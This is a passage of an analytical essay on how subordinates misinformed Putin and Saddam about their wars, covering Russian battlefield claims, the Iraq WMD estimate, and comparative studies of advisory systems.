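The people inside the circle may have been less naive than this account suggests. RUSI's *Did Russia's General Staff Miss Warnings of a Hard Campaign in Ukraine?* calls it a "bold assertion" that the General Staff overlooked the possibility of a long, difficult war. If Rudskoi's planners did foresee one, secrecy can't explain why Putin didn't expect it, and it is unclear whether anyone told him.

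### Isolation and old beliefs

Few people saw Putin in person after the pandemic began. Burns had found him fairly accessible when he was ambassador fifteen years earlier. But when Burns flew to Moscow in November 2021, he could only speak to Putin by phone, because Putin was at his residence on the Black Sea. Burns told him that invading would have disastrous consequences. Putin ignored this and said his intelligence agencies had told him about an American warship just over the horizon, with missiles that could reach him in minutes.

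Putin heard from foreign leaders who disagreed with him before the invasion. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, spent six hours with him in February 2022, and they were on the phone until two in the morning on the day the Security Council met. Biden and the German chancellor also tried to talk him out of invading. Two years of isolation may well have made Putin more suspicious and deprived him of casual conversations in which a colleague might have raised a doubt. If he lacked anyone, it was subordinates who would contradict him.

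Even before the pandemic, Putin may have been getting rid of people who said no to him. Kozak lost his post as deputy prime minister in January 2020. Pertsev's source close to the administration said this was because Kozak knew how to say no and Putin no longer wanted that. Another of Pertsev's sources, a former official, said it was because the new prime minister didn't want such a strong figure in his cabinet. Only the first explanation is about loyalty, but in either case Kozak moved to a less influential job too early for the pandemic to have caused it.

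Putin's beliefs about Ukraine also predated his isolation. He annexed Crimea and started the war in the Donbas in 2014. In July 2021 he published an essay reaching back to the ninth century, arguing that Ukraine could be truly sovereign "only in partnership with Russia". An essay on the history website Brewminate attributes the war to this outlook combined with an increasingly personal dictatorship, and rejects the idea that Russia is imperialist by nature. Sonin (2024), in *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War*, disagrees on that last point and thinks the invasion needed both the Russian imperial tradition and a regime that had decayed into one-man rule.

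Putin's old beliefs explain why he wanted Ukraine better than they explain why he tried to take all of it in 2022. Something must have changed before he made that attempt. The sociologist Konstantin Gaaze, whom Russia.Post's *'Walking a Fine Line'* (2026) interviewed about his book on the war, explains the war by specific decisions, coalitions and disappointed expectations rather than by Putin's character. Kozak's diplomacy fits this account quite well. His attempt at a settlement in Moldova and his meetings with Yermak in Paris in early 2022 both failed, and the invasion followed.

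Egorov and Sonin argue that disastrous decisions like the invasion of Ukraine involve both a monumental miscalculation and institutions that give better-informed subordinates no chance to stop it. Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Egorov's business school, describes Russian decision-making as having "collapsed to just a few people close to Putin who acted like yes-men".

The first half of that description is well supported, but nobody outside the Kremlin knows what the few people Putin consulted told him. The events also differ from Egorov and Sonin's model, in which the ruler picks a poor adviser but always asks him for a report. Putin never asked many of the people who might have helped. The model may describe Rudskoi's planners and the others in the circle, but it doesn't cover Lavrov.

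Their theory implies that the problem would outlast the pandemic, and Kozak's experience fits this. He kept his office in the presidential administration after the invasion, and Putin at one point asked him for ideas on improving the economy. Kozak recommended negotiations with Ukraine and courts free from security service control. Putin rejected all his proposed reforms, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Sole Putin aide to openly oppose invasion of Ukraine* (2025).

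## What Putin was told about his own armed forces

At the televised Security Council meeting, Shoigu listed Ukraine's troops and tanks but left out Russia's. The readiness reports that Putin received privately before the invasion are not public, so we have to use his commanders' plan, their remarks to foreigners and the army's performance to infer what he heard.

### An army for a ten-day war

Shoigu and General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, drew up the plan with the FSB and part of the presidential administration. They assumed that Russia would beat Ukraine's army in the field. RUSI found that the military leadership was confident after more than a decade of modernisation, and that Gerasimov's assurances did much to convince the security services that the plan would work. When the war broke out, he told foreign officials that he commanded the world's second most powerful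 army. He also told the British that Russia had caught up with the United States in conventional forces.

Generals boast to foreigners partly to frighten them, so these remarks don't prove that Gerasimov told Putin the same thing, or even believed it. But he was vouching for an army he ran, in support of a plan he had helped write.

The plan depended on speed. Commanders told their units to drive in road columns, as if on an ordinary march, and to go around any resistance. A timetable captured from the 1st Guards Tank Army near Kyiv scheduled it to be mopping up "individual scattered units" by the tenth day. The planners thought Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more soldiers. RUSI thinks they got this number by assuming a quick victory, not by estimating Ukraine's reserves. Those reserves were large because short contracts and poor pay had sent many trained soldiers back to civilian life since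 2014.

On paper, the Russian army had what it needed. It had 2,433 artillery guns to Ukraine's 1,176, and 3,547 rocket launchers to Ukraine's 1,680. Russia's first strikes hit 75% of Ukraine's fixed air defence sites within 48 hours. Yet Ukraine matched Russia's artillery fire for a month and a half, until it began to run out of shells. By June Russia was firing ten times as much as Ukraine. An honest officer who relied on gun counts in February would have overestimated Russia's advantage in March, although his forecast would have been right by June.

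The army's weaknesses were harder to count. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, blames poor planning, serious supply problems and low combat readiness for the invasion's failures. According to RUSI, Russia also assembled its wartime units from parts of different formations and lacked the junior leaders to make them work as one. Russia also invaded without calling up its reserves.

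It is hard to say whether anyone lied to Putin about readiness. A battalion can be ready for a ten-day drive against light resistance but not for a long war, and because of the secrecy before the invasion, most commanders didn't know which to prepare for. Many outside observers also overrated the Russian army. RUSI thinks the plan could have succeeded if the army had carried it out competently. It thinks the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society mattered much less than the apparent failure to ask what would happen if an assumption was wrong. It found no sign that the planners had used a red team, an independent group that looks for flaws in a plan.

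Once the fighting started, false reports did more obvious harm. RUSI noticed that Russian ground forces kept attacking where they had already failed until someone higher up changed the order. A senior commander who hears that a failing attack is going well has no reason to change the order.

### What Washington and London claimed in March 2022

On 30 March 2022, five weeks into the war, the White House communications director, Kate Bedingfield, said the United States had information that Putin "felt misled by the Russian military" and that this had caused persistent tension with his commanders. She said the United States also believed his advisers were misinforming him about the army's performance and the damage from sanctions because they were "too afraid to tell him the truth". She cited unspecified intelligence and declined to elaborate, according to TribLive's *Putin 'misinformed' by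 his advisers on the war, White House says* (2022).

Madhani and Merchant (2022) reported for the Associated Press that the intelligence also indicated Putin was aware of the problem with his information. This partly conflicts with the claim that he was being misled, because a leader who has caught his generals misleading him is likely to trust their next report less.

The National Interest's *Are Putin's Advisers Lying to Him About the War in Ukraine?* quotes an example from an anonymous American official, who said Putin had not known that his army was using conscripts in Ukraine and losing them. Early in March Putin had told the public that no conscripts were fighting, and the Defence Ministry admitted the next day that some were. He may have been repeating what the ministry had told him, or he may have lied and then had to let the ministry correct him. Either way, he had known about the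 conscripts for three weeks by the time the official spoke.

Jeremy Fleming, the head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, repeated the accusation on 31 March in *Director GCHQ's speech on global security amid war in Ukraine* (Fleming, 2022). But he was more careful than the news reports suggested. The National (2022) quotes him as saying, in the same sentence, that the advisers were afraid to tell Putin the truth and that the extent of the misjudgements "must be crystal clear to the regime". The AFP report that BSS (2022) carried led with the advisers' fear.

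The American and British governments both had an interest in publicising the claim that Putin was being misled. Fleming said the allies were publishing "deeply secret intelligence" to get ahead of Putin's information war. The Hill's *US says Putin feels 'misled' by Russian military* describes Bedingfield's statement as part of a pattern of releasing intelligence to disrupt Moscow's plans. If Putin believed that his generals were deceiving him, he might dismiss some of them in the middle of a war, which would suit Washington whether or not the accusation was true. Britain's agreement adds little support to the American claim, because the two countries share intelligence.

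American officials had been right that Putin would invade, so they clearly had some good sources. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said their claims that Putin was being misinformed showed a "complete non-understanding" of the Kremlin. The Moscow Times (2022) noted that nobody could independently confirm the American and British reports. Officers may plausibly have been softening the news in March 2022, and RUSI's later work on dishonest reporting in the army makes this more plausible, but Putin could see for himself that Kyiv had not fallen.

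### Prigozhin's accusations

In the first half of 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned the Wagner mercenary company, repeatedly and publicly accused Shoigu and Gerasimov of depriving his men of ammunition. On 23 June he said that the Defence Ministry had deceived the public and the president about the reasons for the war by pretending that Ukraine and NATO were about to attack. That night he began a mutiny. His men took over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow before he called them back. Two months later he died in a plane crash.

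Prigozhin had known Putin for years and had men at the front, so he could have given him useful information that bypassed the defence ministry. But he was also protecting his business, because the ministry had ordered his fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Anyone in Russia who wanted to say that the war was based on a lie also had good reason to present Putin as its victim. Prigozhin's accusation that Putin was deceived is therefore weak evidence of what Putin believed.

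Some bad news was reaching Putin by then. Ten days before the mutiny, he told a televised meeting of war correspondents that the army had lacked drones, precision weapons and communications equipment.

A few weeks after the mutiny, Major General Ivan Popov, the commander of the 58th Army, lost his post. In a leaked voice message, he said his superiors had removed him for telling them about his troops' heavy losses and their lack of equipment for locating Ukrainian guns. In 2024 investigators arrested him for fraud, and a court later sentenced him to five years. He may have been guilty, but other officers would have noticed that the general who had complained went to prison.

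The arrests of 2024 mostly involved the ministry itself. In April investigators detained a deputy defence minister, Timur Ivanov, for bribery. In May Putin replaced Shoigu with an economist, Andrei Belousov, and more arrests followed. The charges were about money, not false reports, but an official who has stolen the money for a warehouse of equipment needs paperwork showing that the warehouse is full. If Putin was punishing anyone for misleading him, he was lenient with the two most senior men, making Shoigu secretary of the Security Council and keeping Gerasimov in his job.

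### Kupiansk, taken twice

Ukraine retook Kupiansk, a railway town in the Kharkiv region, in September 2022. In the summer of 2025 Russian troops were approaching it again. Morozov cites a pro-Russian Telegram channel that reported, based on soldiers' accounts, that much of the area was a "grey zone" where small groups moved through the forests without really occupying it.

On 20 November 2025, the general in charge of the western sector told Putin at a command post that his forces had "completed the liberation" of Kupiansk, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Captured Key City of Kupiansk* (2025). Gerasimov reported the same. Ukraine immediately denied it, and the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState showed most of the town under Ukrainian control, as Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported. Three weeks later Zelensky recorded a message from Kupiansk, and a Ukrainian commander said that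 no more than 200 Russians were left inside, completely cut off, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Zelensky records message from Kupyansk amid reports of Ukrainian counterattack* (2025).

The generals hadn't made everything up. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the fighting, later wrote in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 20, 2026* (ISW, 2026) that Ukrainian counterattacks had recaptured much of Kupiansk from November 2025 onwards. So Russian soldiers must have been in much of the town. An officer with a few men hiding in cellars in each district can persuade himself that his side holds the town, but he can't honestly tell the president that the job is complete.

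A false report of a capture also makes later reports harder to write. By May 2026 Gerasimov was claiming advances west of Kupiansk, but in June Putin said that his troops were closing in on the town. *Putin Claims Russian Forces Are Closing In on Kupyansk* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian battalion commander, asked about Putin's claim, had seen no increase in attacks. On 16 October Gerasimov told Putin on camera that Kupiansk was in Russian hands, nearly a year after he had first said so.

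### The growing gap

Kupiansk was one of many such claims in 2026, and ISW compared several of them with what it could confirm.

| Period in 2026 | Russian claim | ISW's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January to 21 April | Over 1,700 sq km and 80 settlements taken | 381.5 sq km and 13 settlements taken |
| September | 1,301 sq km taken | Net loss of about 80 sq km |
| 1 September to 16 October | Over 1,800 sq km and 92 settlements taken | Net loss of 122 sq km |

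Gerasimov made the first and third claims, and Putin made the second. The April estimate is from ISW's assessment of 21 April. For September, Smart and Pfarrer's *Putin Claimed a Surging Offensive. The Map Shows a Different War* (2026) gives ISW's figures as 176 sq km gained and 256 lost. It adds that ISW confirmed some of the Ukrainian gains late, so part of the loss happened before September. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin claims Russia seized 1,301 square kilometers in September* (2026) puts the loss at up to 175 sq km. The October comparison comes from Командиры Провала's *Пять километров до Запорожья* (2026), an investigation on a Russian-language site with anonymous authors.

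ISW can count only the advances it has evidence for, and it probably misses some, but it is unlikely to have missed a thousand square kilometres in a month. The difference between gross and net gains does not fully explain the gap either, since even the 176 sq km that ISW credits to Russia for September is less than a seventh of what Putin claimed.

The Russian General Staff's errors about captured territory accumulate because nobody corrects the old ones. In January its figures exceeded independent ones by 1,000 to 1,900 sq km, and by late September the difference was over 5,000 sq km, almost twice the size of Luxembourg, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Putin odznaczył generała za zdobycie miasta, w którym ten nigdy nie był* (2026). The difference grew by an average of roughly 400 to 500 sq km a month. The article's headline suggests one reason for the errors, which is that Putin decorated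 a general for capturing a town the general had never visited.

On 16 October Putin himself claimed gains of 6,500 sq km for the year. Quinn (2026), in *Putin Brutally Mocked by His Own for Bogus War Briefing*, calculates that this is five times what DeepState's map shows. Quinn also writes that it is only about 45% above independent monitors' total, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

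### Sviatohirsk

On 1 September 2026, during a trip to Kyrgyzstan, Putin announced that his army had taken the town of Sviatohirsk, in the Donetsk region, the day before. He also said on the trip that he had a "pretty objective" understanding of the front. A few days later, the commander of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps published a video of himself walking through the town.

Verbalaitis (2026), in *Putin's Battlefield Boasts Collapse in Humiliating Fashion*, explains how this could have happened. Ukraine had begun a counterattack in the area in May and had retaken as much as 200 sq km. The corps leading it stopped publishing footage, and independent mappers kept quiet too. Russian units posted nothing, and one of the mappers thought this was because they didn't want to show the Ukrainians advancing. Russian channels had described the attack as a failure.

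Some of this was successful Ukrainian deception, which could have fooled an honest staff officer in Moscow. But the Russian soldiers near Sviatohirsk must have known that they weren't in the town, and the false claim that Russia held it entered the reports somewhere between them and Putin. Putin had very little to gain from claiming a town that a Ukrainian general could film that week, so he probably believed what he said. Of the cases from these two years, this one looks most like a false report that fooled him.

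### The bloggers

Pro-war bloggers on Telegram, many with contacts in the army, are the main Russian source of battlefield news outside the chain of command. After the first Kupiansk claim, one channel asked what had happened to the 18 Ukrainian battalions that the command had earlier declared encircled there. Another, close to the Defence Ministry, called the reports "smoke and mirrors". Litnarovych (2025) collected these comments in *Russian War Bloggers Accuse General Staff Head Gerasimov of Misleading Putin*, for a Ukrainian state-backed outlet that had an interest in publicising them. But the bloggers are better witnesses on this point than anyone in Kyiv, because they want Russia to win and have no motive to invent Russian failures.

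Pro-war bloggers are a patchy substitute for honest reports. Some of them wrote off the Ukrainian counterattack near Sviatohirsk, and Clement Molin, a French student and open-source analyst, eventually revealed its success. For a long time the bloggers were also careful about whom they blamed. Igor Girkin, a former officer who had helped start the war in the Donbas, insulted Putin personally and got a four-year sentence in January 2024. After Sviatohirsk, the channel Rybar blamed "systematic lies", and bloggers with Kremlin connections generally faulted the local command. The response to the October briefing was bolder. One pro-war blogger wrote that psychiatrists, addiction specialists and gerontologists should comment, which could have been aimed at either Gerasimov, who was 71, or Putin, who was 74.

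No public evidence shows how much of this Putin reads. His officials presumably do, and they decide what to pass on.

### The CIA director's visit

In September 2026, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* relayed a report from Agentstvo, an independent Russian outlet. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, had come to Moscow and urged Russia to make peace as soon as possible because its military and economic position was getting worse. Ratcliffe met Naryshkin of the SVR and Bortnikov of the FSB. Putin had cleared time to see him too, but changed his mind when he heard what Ratcliffe had said.

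Agentstvo's source, someone close to the Kremlin, said Ratcliffe had made it sound as though Zelensky were already on a hill in Moscow, watching the Kremlin through binoculars. "Everyone understands that isn't the case," the source added.

If the story is accurate, a pessimistic assessment reached Putin and he declined to hear the rest. That would be his own error or judgement rather than distortion by his subordinates. But he heard the message second-hand, after the meetings with his spy chiefs, and nobody knows whether they repeated it faithfully or made it sound as silly as the source did. The story also rests on that one source. Other outlets gave other reasons for the trip, including a warning not to attack the Baltic states, and President Trump called the trip "semi-routine".

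Putin had some reason to doubt the gloomy American forecast. Ratcliffe's government wanted a deal, and the forecast was a good argument for one. American intelligence had also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall in 72 hours.

### Does Putin know?

Televised briefings are poor evidence of what Putin hears in private. He and Gerasimov know that foreigners are watching, and some of the claims seem to have been meant for them. In October 2025, Gerasimov reported that Russia had encircled large Ukrainian forces. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 26, 2025* (2025) cites a Russian blogger's suggestion that Gerasimov wanted Trump to "request mercy" for them. In January 2026, ISW itself concluded that the false claims were part of an effort to influence American decisions about the peace talks. Smart and Pfarrer similarly call Putin's claims a bluff to make the West push Ukraine into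 giving up the rest of Donetsk.

On this view, Putin knows roughly how the war is going and continues it anyway. His remark in June about closing in on Kupiansk supports this, because he would not have said that if he had believed the November report that Russia had already taken the city. So does the number of people who have told him otherwise. In a later assessment, on 22 May, ISW saw some recognition among the Russian elite that the war was not going well, and thought the Kremlin was still committed to its original aims.

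But six days earlier ISW had suggested that the high command might be "unaware of or unwilling to admit" the truth even to itself, and might be planning operations based on its own falsehoods. Gerasimov's claims had become more extreme than those of the most optimistic Russian nationalists, whereas a cynical propagandist would want to keep his claims believable. Michael Nacke, a Russian opposition journalist, also guesses that Putin may not understand his army's position because his generals' reports are too optimistic, as he told the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал (*Путіну можуть брехати*, 2026).

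The Russian army may show the public one map and give its planners another, which nobody outside has seen. Putin almost certainly knows that Russia has failed to conquer Ukraine in more than four years, and he probably treats some of the public figures as propaganda. He could still be wrong about which towns his troops hold and how soon the next ones will fall. According to 24 Канал, he was counting on controlling the whole Donetsk region by the end of 2026. If his private maps looked anything like the public ones, that goal would have seemed much closer than it was, and he would have had little reason to accept a compromise if he thought he was months from winning.

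## Iraq and Russia compared with each other and with other governments

Officials in Baghdad and Moscow both told their leaders of victories that had not happened. But they risked different punishments for honesty and knew different amounts about the war their leader expected or planned.

| | Iraq under Saddam | Russia under Putin |
|---|---|---|
| Who got the top posts | Relatives and men too timid to plot, with some able exceptions | Long-serving colleagues, who mostly kept their posts after failures |
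| What bad news cost its bearer | Dismissal or prison; reportedly death in one case | Embarrassment or a smaller job; prison for one general, officially for fraud |
| Who had access to the leader | His sons, his secretary and a few ministers | A handful of people, apparently not including the foreign minister |
| Whether accurate information existed | Yes, about the army | Yes, about Ukrainian opinion; less clearly about the army |
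| Whether it reached the top | Rarely about the army; usually about banned weapons and American troop numbers | Kozak's warning apparently did; nobody knows about the polls |
| What the leader already believed | Americans could not bear casualties, and a coup was the greater danger | Ukrainians and Russians were one people, and the West would do little |

The biggest difference between Iraq and Russia is what an official risked by speaking up. Saddam reportedly killed his health minister for giving advice that Saddam had requested. When Dmitry Kozak spoke up, Putin gave his work to a rival but let Kozak stay in office for three and a half years.

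Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, describe a harsher Russia, where officials widely understood that honesty would bring humiliation, prison or death. Putin did humiliate Naryshkin, but the evidence on prison is less clear, and no public evidence shows that Putin killed an official for a gloomy report. Officials may still expect worse than has happened so far, as Iraqi officers did after hearing what Saddam had done to supposed plotters.

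Russian reports don't look much more honest than Iraqi ones, as we would expect if fear of death were the main cause of false reports. The comparison is rough because only the Iraqi files are open. Fear of losing a career, or just of looking foolish, seems to be enough to make subordinates misinform their leaders. Even in Iraq, Qusay apparently hid the broken vehicles from his father out of embarrassment.

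The two governments also failed at different points. Iraqi generals knew that a war was possible and kept quiet about their army's weaknesses. Many Russian officials did not know there was a plan to invade, so they could not raise problems with it.

Russian staff officers also have a narrower job than their Western counterparts. According to Gustafson and colleagues, a NATO staff studies the ground and the enemy, drafts several possible plans and helps the commander choose one. In the Russian system, the commander decides what to do and the staff works out how to do it. Even an honest officer on such a staff may never have occasion to say that the plan is bad.

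### The American estimate of October 2002

American analysts faced none of these dangers, yet they were almost completely wrong about Iraq's weapons. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement for the president and Congress, prepared in about three weeks. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. In fact Iraq had no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. The agencies were right that some of its missiles broke the UN's range limit.

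The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the estimate's nuclear judgement, and the Energy Department's experts doubted that certain aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were meant for enriching uranium. Both put their objections into the estimate. Iraqi officers who disagreed with Saddam had no such opportunity. But only a handful of members of Congress read the estimate, according to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, a review of Steve Coll's history of the war's origins.

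Two official inquiries looked for political pressure on the analysts. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. The committee blamed a shared assumption that Iraq had the weapons, which led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof. It found no sign that officials had forced analysts to change their conclusions.

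A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb agreed in March 2005 that nobody had made the analysts change their judgements, which it called "dead wrong". But it thought they had worked in a climate that did not encourage doubt about the accepted view. The commission had no authority to examine how politicians had used the intelligence.

The commission also described a case closer to information distortion. Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons came from one Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. Some CIA officers seriously doubted him before the war, but their doubts did not reach the policymakers relying on him, even though nobody would have gone to prison for passing them on.

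The Americans misjudged Iraq's weapons mostly because of their own assumptions. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN about intercepted messages in which senior Iraqis ordered a site to be cleaned before inspectors arrived. Iraqi files later showed that the officials were worried about traces of a programme that had ended long before (Helfont, 2023, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*). Someone who was sure that Iraq had weapons would naturally take those messages as evidence of a cover-up. The Americans had caught Iraq lying about its weapons before, so their assumption was fairly reasonable.

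Honest experts can also be wrong when they contradict what their government wants to hear. Bush's officials falsely claimed that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. Paul Pillar, the senior US intelligence analyst for the region, later argued that nobody should have expected such a link, because Saddam ran a secular dictatorship. Helfont found that Iraqi agents had met Osama bin Laden in 1995, with Saddam's approval, and apparently lost touch with him after he moved to Afghanistan. Iraq had no part in the attacks of 2001, but Pillar was wrong to infer from Saddam's secular rule that there would be no contact.

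The White House was not very interested in being corrected. By early 2003 the inspectors had found no significant weapons programmes, even at sites the CIA had told them to search. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, replied that one should be careful about drawing conclusions in a totalitarian state. *The Icarus Trap* argues that Bush had effectively decided on war before the inspectors returned and that his administration exaggerated the intelligence to support his decision. The failure was mostly that the White House did not listen, and analysts who told the president everything they knew might not have prevented it.

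Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, presents a model in which such a failure can be deliberate. He argues that states will often choose not to gather information about their opponents, and treats American planning for Iraq as a case of wilful ignorance. His examples include Iraq's weapons, the number of troops needed and the conditions they would find after the war.

Saddam made a similar mistake about the Americans. Coll believes Saddam assumed the CIA already knew he had no banned weapons, because he thought the agency was too powerful to get such a big question wrong.

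### Who doubted the warnings about Ukraine

The American and British governments correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine. Much of Europe didn't believe them, but the Baltic states did. Estonia's foreign intelligence service judged that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February 2022.

French military intelligence had a clear picture of the Russian build-up. But its analysts thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost", as France's chief of defence staff put it, and that Russia had other options. They also expected Russia to wait for better weather before any attack. According to Gustafson and colleagues, intelligence from allies changed their minds only on the evening before the invasion.

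The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, reportedly told the CIA director that Russia would not invade Ukraine. Kahl was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out. He later described the British and Americans as "a little more courageous" in their assessments, and pointed out that they had got the timing wrong before. Officials had suggested 20 January and 16 February as likely dates.

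In Kyiv, an intelligence adviser close to Zelensky thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the Donbas, where they had been fighting since 2014. They thought the troops to the north were a diversion, partly because the ground there was bad for an offensive.

Zelensky also had political reasons for playing the danger down. Talk of war was damaging the economy, by one estimate costing it more than $15 billion, and he feared panic would make people flee the country. His commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster, but politics held him back. At least one senior subordinate was therefore urging Zelensky to prepare for something worse, so his government doesn't seem to have been made up of yes-men.

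Gustafson and colleagues blame the French and Ukrainian mistakes on mirror imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. The French were right that the invasion would do Russia terrible harm, but they assumed that Putin knew this too. Washington correctly predicted that Putin would invade but badly misjudged what would happen next. The better a government understood Russia's chances, the more reason it had to doubt that a sensible ruler would attack. Foreigners find it hard to predict a misinformed leader because they don't know which facts he is missing.

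The consequences of being wrong differed too. General Eric Vidaud, who headed French military intelligence, lost his job within weeks, reportedly for inadequate briefing on the threat to Ukraine. Sergei Beseda kept his for more than two years. A French intelligence chief risked more than a Russian one by making a wrong forecast, though probably less by telling leaders something they did not want to hear.

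### Why outsiders overrated the Russian army

Others besides Washington expected a quick Russian victory. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's national security council, recalled being told that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien treat such forecasts as a scandal. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, their report for CSIS, O'Brien says the expert community "grossly overestimated" Russia's army and was remarkably certain of its estimate.

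In his foreword to the report, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reprinted, the historian Hew Strachan lists eight bad assumptions behind the forecasts. Several of them rely on counts of troops and weapons. Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160. But it had gathered only about 175,000 troops on the border, far too few for a front of about 1,000 kilometres. These counts also leave out morale and whether people are defending their homes.

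Strachan thinks the Americans also expected Russia to fight as they would have, with a "shock and awe" bombing campaign. They expected a guerrilla war to follow Ukraine's defeat because they had experienced the same in Afghanistan and Iraq. Gustafson and colleagues suggest that the rapid collapse of the Afghan government in 2021 also made analysts reluctant to be optimistic about another American partner.

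Some accurate information about Ukraine never reached the people making the forecasts. British, American and Canadian soldiers had been training Ukrainian units for years and had a good idea of how well they could fight. According to Strachan, British officials treated the trainers' reports as a matter of military diplomacy, kept them in a separate file and did not share them at a higher level. Classifying the reports this way was enough to hold them back, even if no trainer was afraid to speak openly.

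In *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), the political scientist Bettina Renz rejects the criticism of the experts. She writes that a quick Russian victory was "far from a consensus view" among them, and argues that specialists had warned against exaggerating Russia's strength but that few people listened. In 2016, for example, the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll warned that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger.

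Renz blames policymakers and pundits who went from underestimating Russia to overestimating it. In January 2014 the NATO Defense College held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?", which concluded that Russia was neither a threat nor a partner. Russia seized Crimea a few weeks later. Western officials had missed this coming, and they began to credit Putin with almost mystical strategic powers. She adds that defence debates favour worst-case estimates, because people use them to argue about military spending.

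Other commentators think nobody could have done much better. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) objects to the CSIS report, arguing that wars are inherently hard to predict. That is true, but it is a better defence of a vague forecast than of a confident one that turned out to be wrong.

Careful study of Russia's army also misled analysts, because the army did not fight the way it had trained. *Strange Debacle* (War on the Rocks, 2022) points out that the invasion plan ignored the army's own strategy, doctrine and exercises, and did not put one commander in charge. The article also mentions that reports were falsified inside the Russian forces, so some of the Russian figures that foreigners relied on may have been false.

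This weakens the argument that Washington's forecast was independent of Moscow's. American analysts were partly assessing the same army, which looked stronger than it was, and Western defence officials, like Russian generals, had reasons to exaggerate its strength. The agreement between the two forecasts still suggests that an honest Russian officer could have expected a quick victory, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

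### Studies of many governments

Two wars can't show whether the type of government makes much difference. Some political scientists have therefore compared large numbers of states.

Jessica Weeks, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), studied which governments started military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She sorted dictatorships by whether powerful insiders could hold the leader to account, and by whether those insiders were civilians or soldiers. Personalist rulers, who answer to nobody, and military juntas both started more conflicts than democracies did. Civilian dictatorships with a strong party elite were about as peaceful as democracies.

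In her explanation, a personalist ruler has less to fear from losing a war because nobody can easily remove him for it, and violent men are more likely to become such rulers. Neither reason requires anyone to lie, so Saddam might have invaded Kuwait even with an accurate briefing.

Erica Frantz and Natasha Ezrow (2011) argue in *The Politics of Dictatorship* that personalist dictators get worse military intelligence than juntas or ruling parties do. Officers and party officials usually have to work their way up, which gives them some training and a position of their own. A personalist ruler chooses his advisers himself, often from friends and family, and people who depend on him entirely will not report what he doesn't want to hear.

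Frantz and Ezrow therefore expect personalist rulers to misread other states' threats more often, and they test this by looking at how dictators responded to threats in international disputes. They write that tests throughout their book consistently link a dictatorship's institutions to its behavior, even though regimes change and are hard to classify. But a ruler who ignores a threat and regrets it may have misread it, or he may have understood it and gambled, and large datasets rarely record what he privately believed.

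Tyler Jost did not divide governments into democracies and dictatorships. He classified the institutions that bring information to a leader in 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of Jost's book, summarises his main types:

- In an integrated system, the diplomats, soldiers and spies all advise the leader and can check one another's claims.
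- In a siloed system, each agency reports up to the leader but does not compare notes with the others.
- In a fragmented system, the leader largely leaves the agencies out of his decisions, so they have little reason to look for information he might need.

Jost found that states with integrated systems were more likely to achieve their goals in international crises. The type of system predicted performance better than whether the state was a democracy. In Jost's classification, Saddam's security agencies were siloed because he forbade them to communicate without permission. Putin's government before the invasion looks largely fragmented.

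Democratic leaders have chosen bad advisory systems too. In 1962 Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, sidelined his military advisers and escalated a border dispute with China, which led to war. The advisers had feared that Chinese deployments made India's new outposts impossible to hold, according to Jost's *Bureaucracies at War*. President Lyndon Johnson made many of his Vietnam decisions at informal Tuesday lunches instead of in the National Security Council. War games had repeatedly forecast that bombing North Vietnam would not end its support for the insurgency in the south.

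Jost thinks leaders choose bad systems because good ones are politically dangerous. Officials who know a lot and talk to one another can embarrass an elected leader or organise a coup against a dictator. Even a president with no reason to fear a coup may avoid meeting with officials who could leak that they had disagreed with him. Jost's argument extends the loyalty-competence trade-off from individuals to whole institutions.

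Oriana Skylar Mastro, the reviewer, admires the book but doubts that officials usually have the right answer. They also work with incomplete evidence, and different agencies can read the same facts differently. A leader may also dismiss good information because it contradicts what he believes.

The American estimate of 2002 supports her doubts. The agencies shared their views, and two objected in writing. But checking one another's work helps much less when everyone starts from the same assumption and relies on the same few sources. Jost's finding is about averages, so one failure doesn't refute it. But more secure and capable governments may both choose integrated systems and, for other reasons, handle crises better.

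### What fear and loyalty still explain

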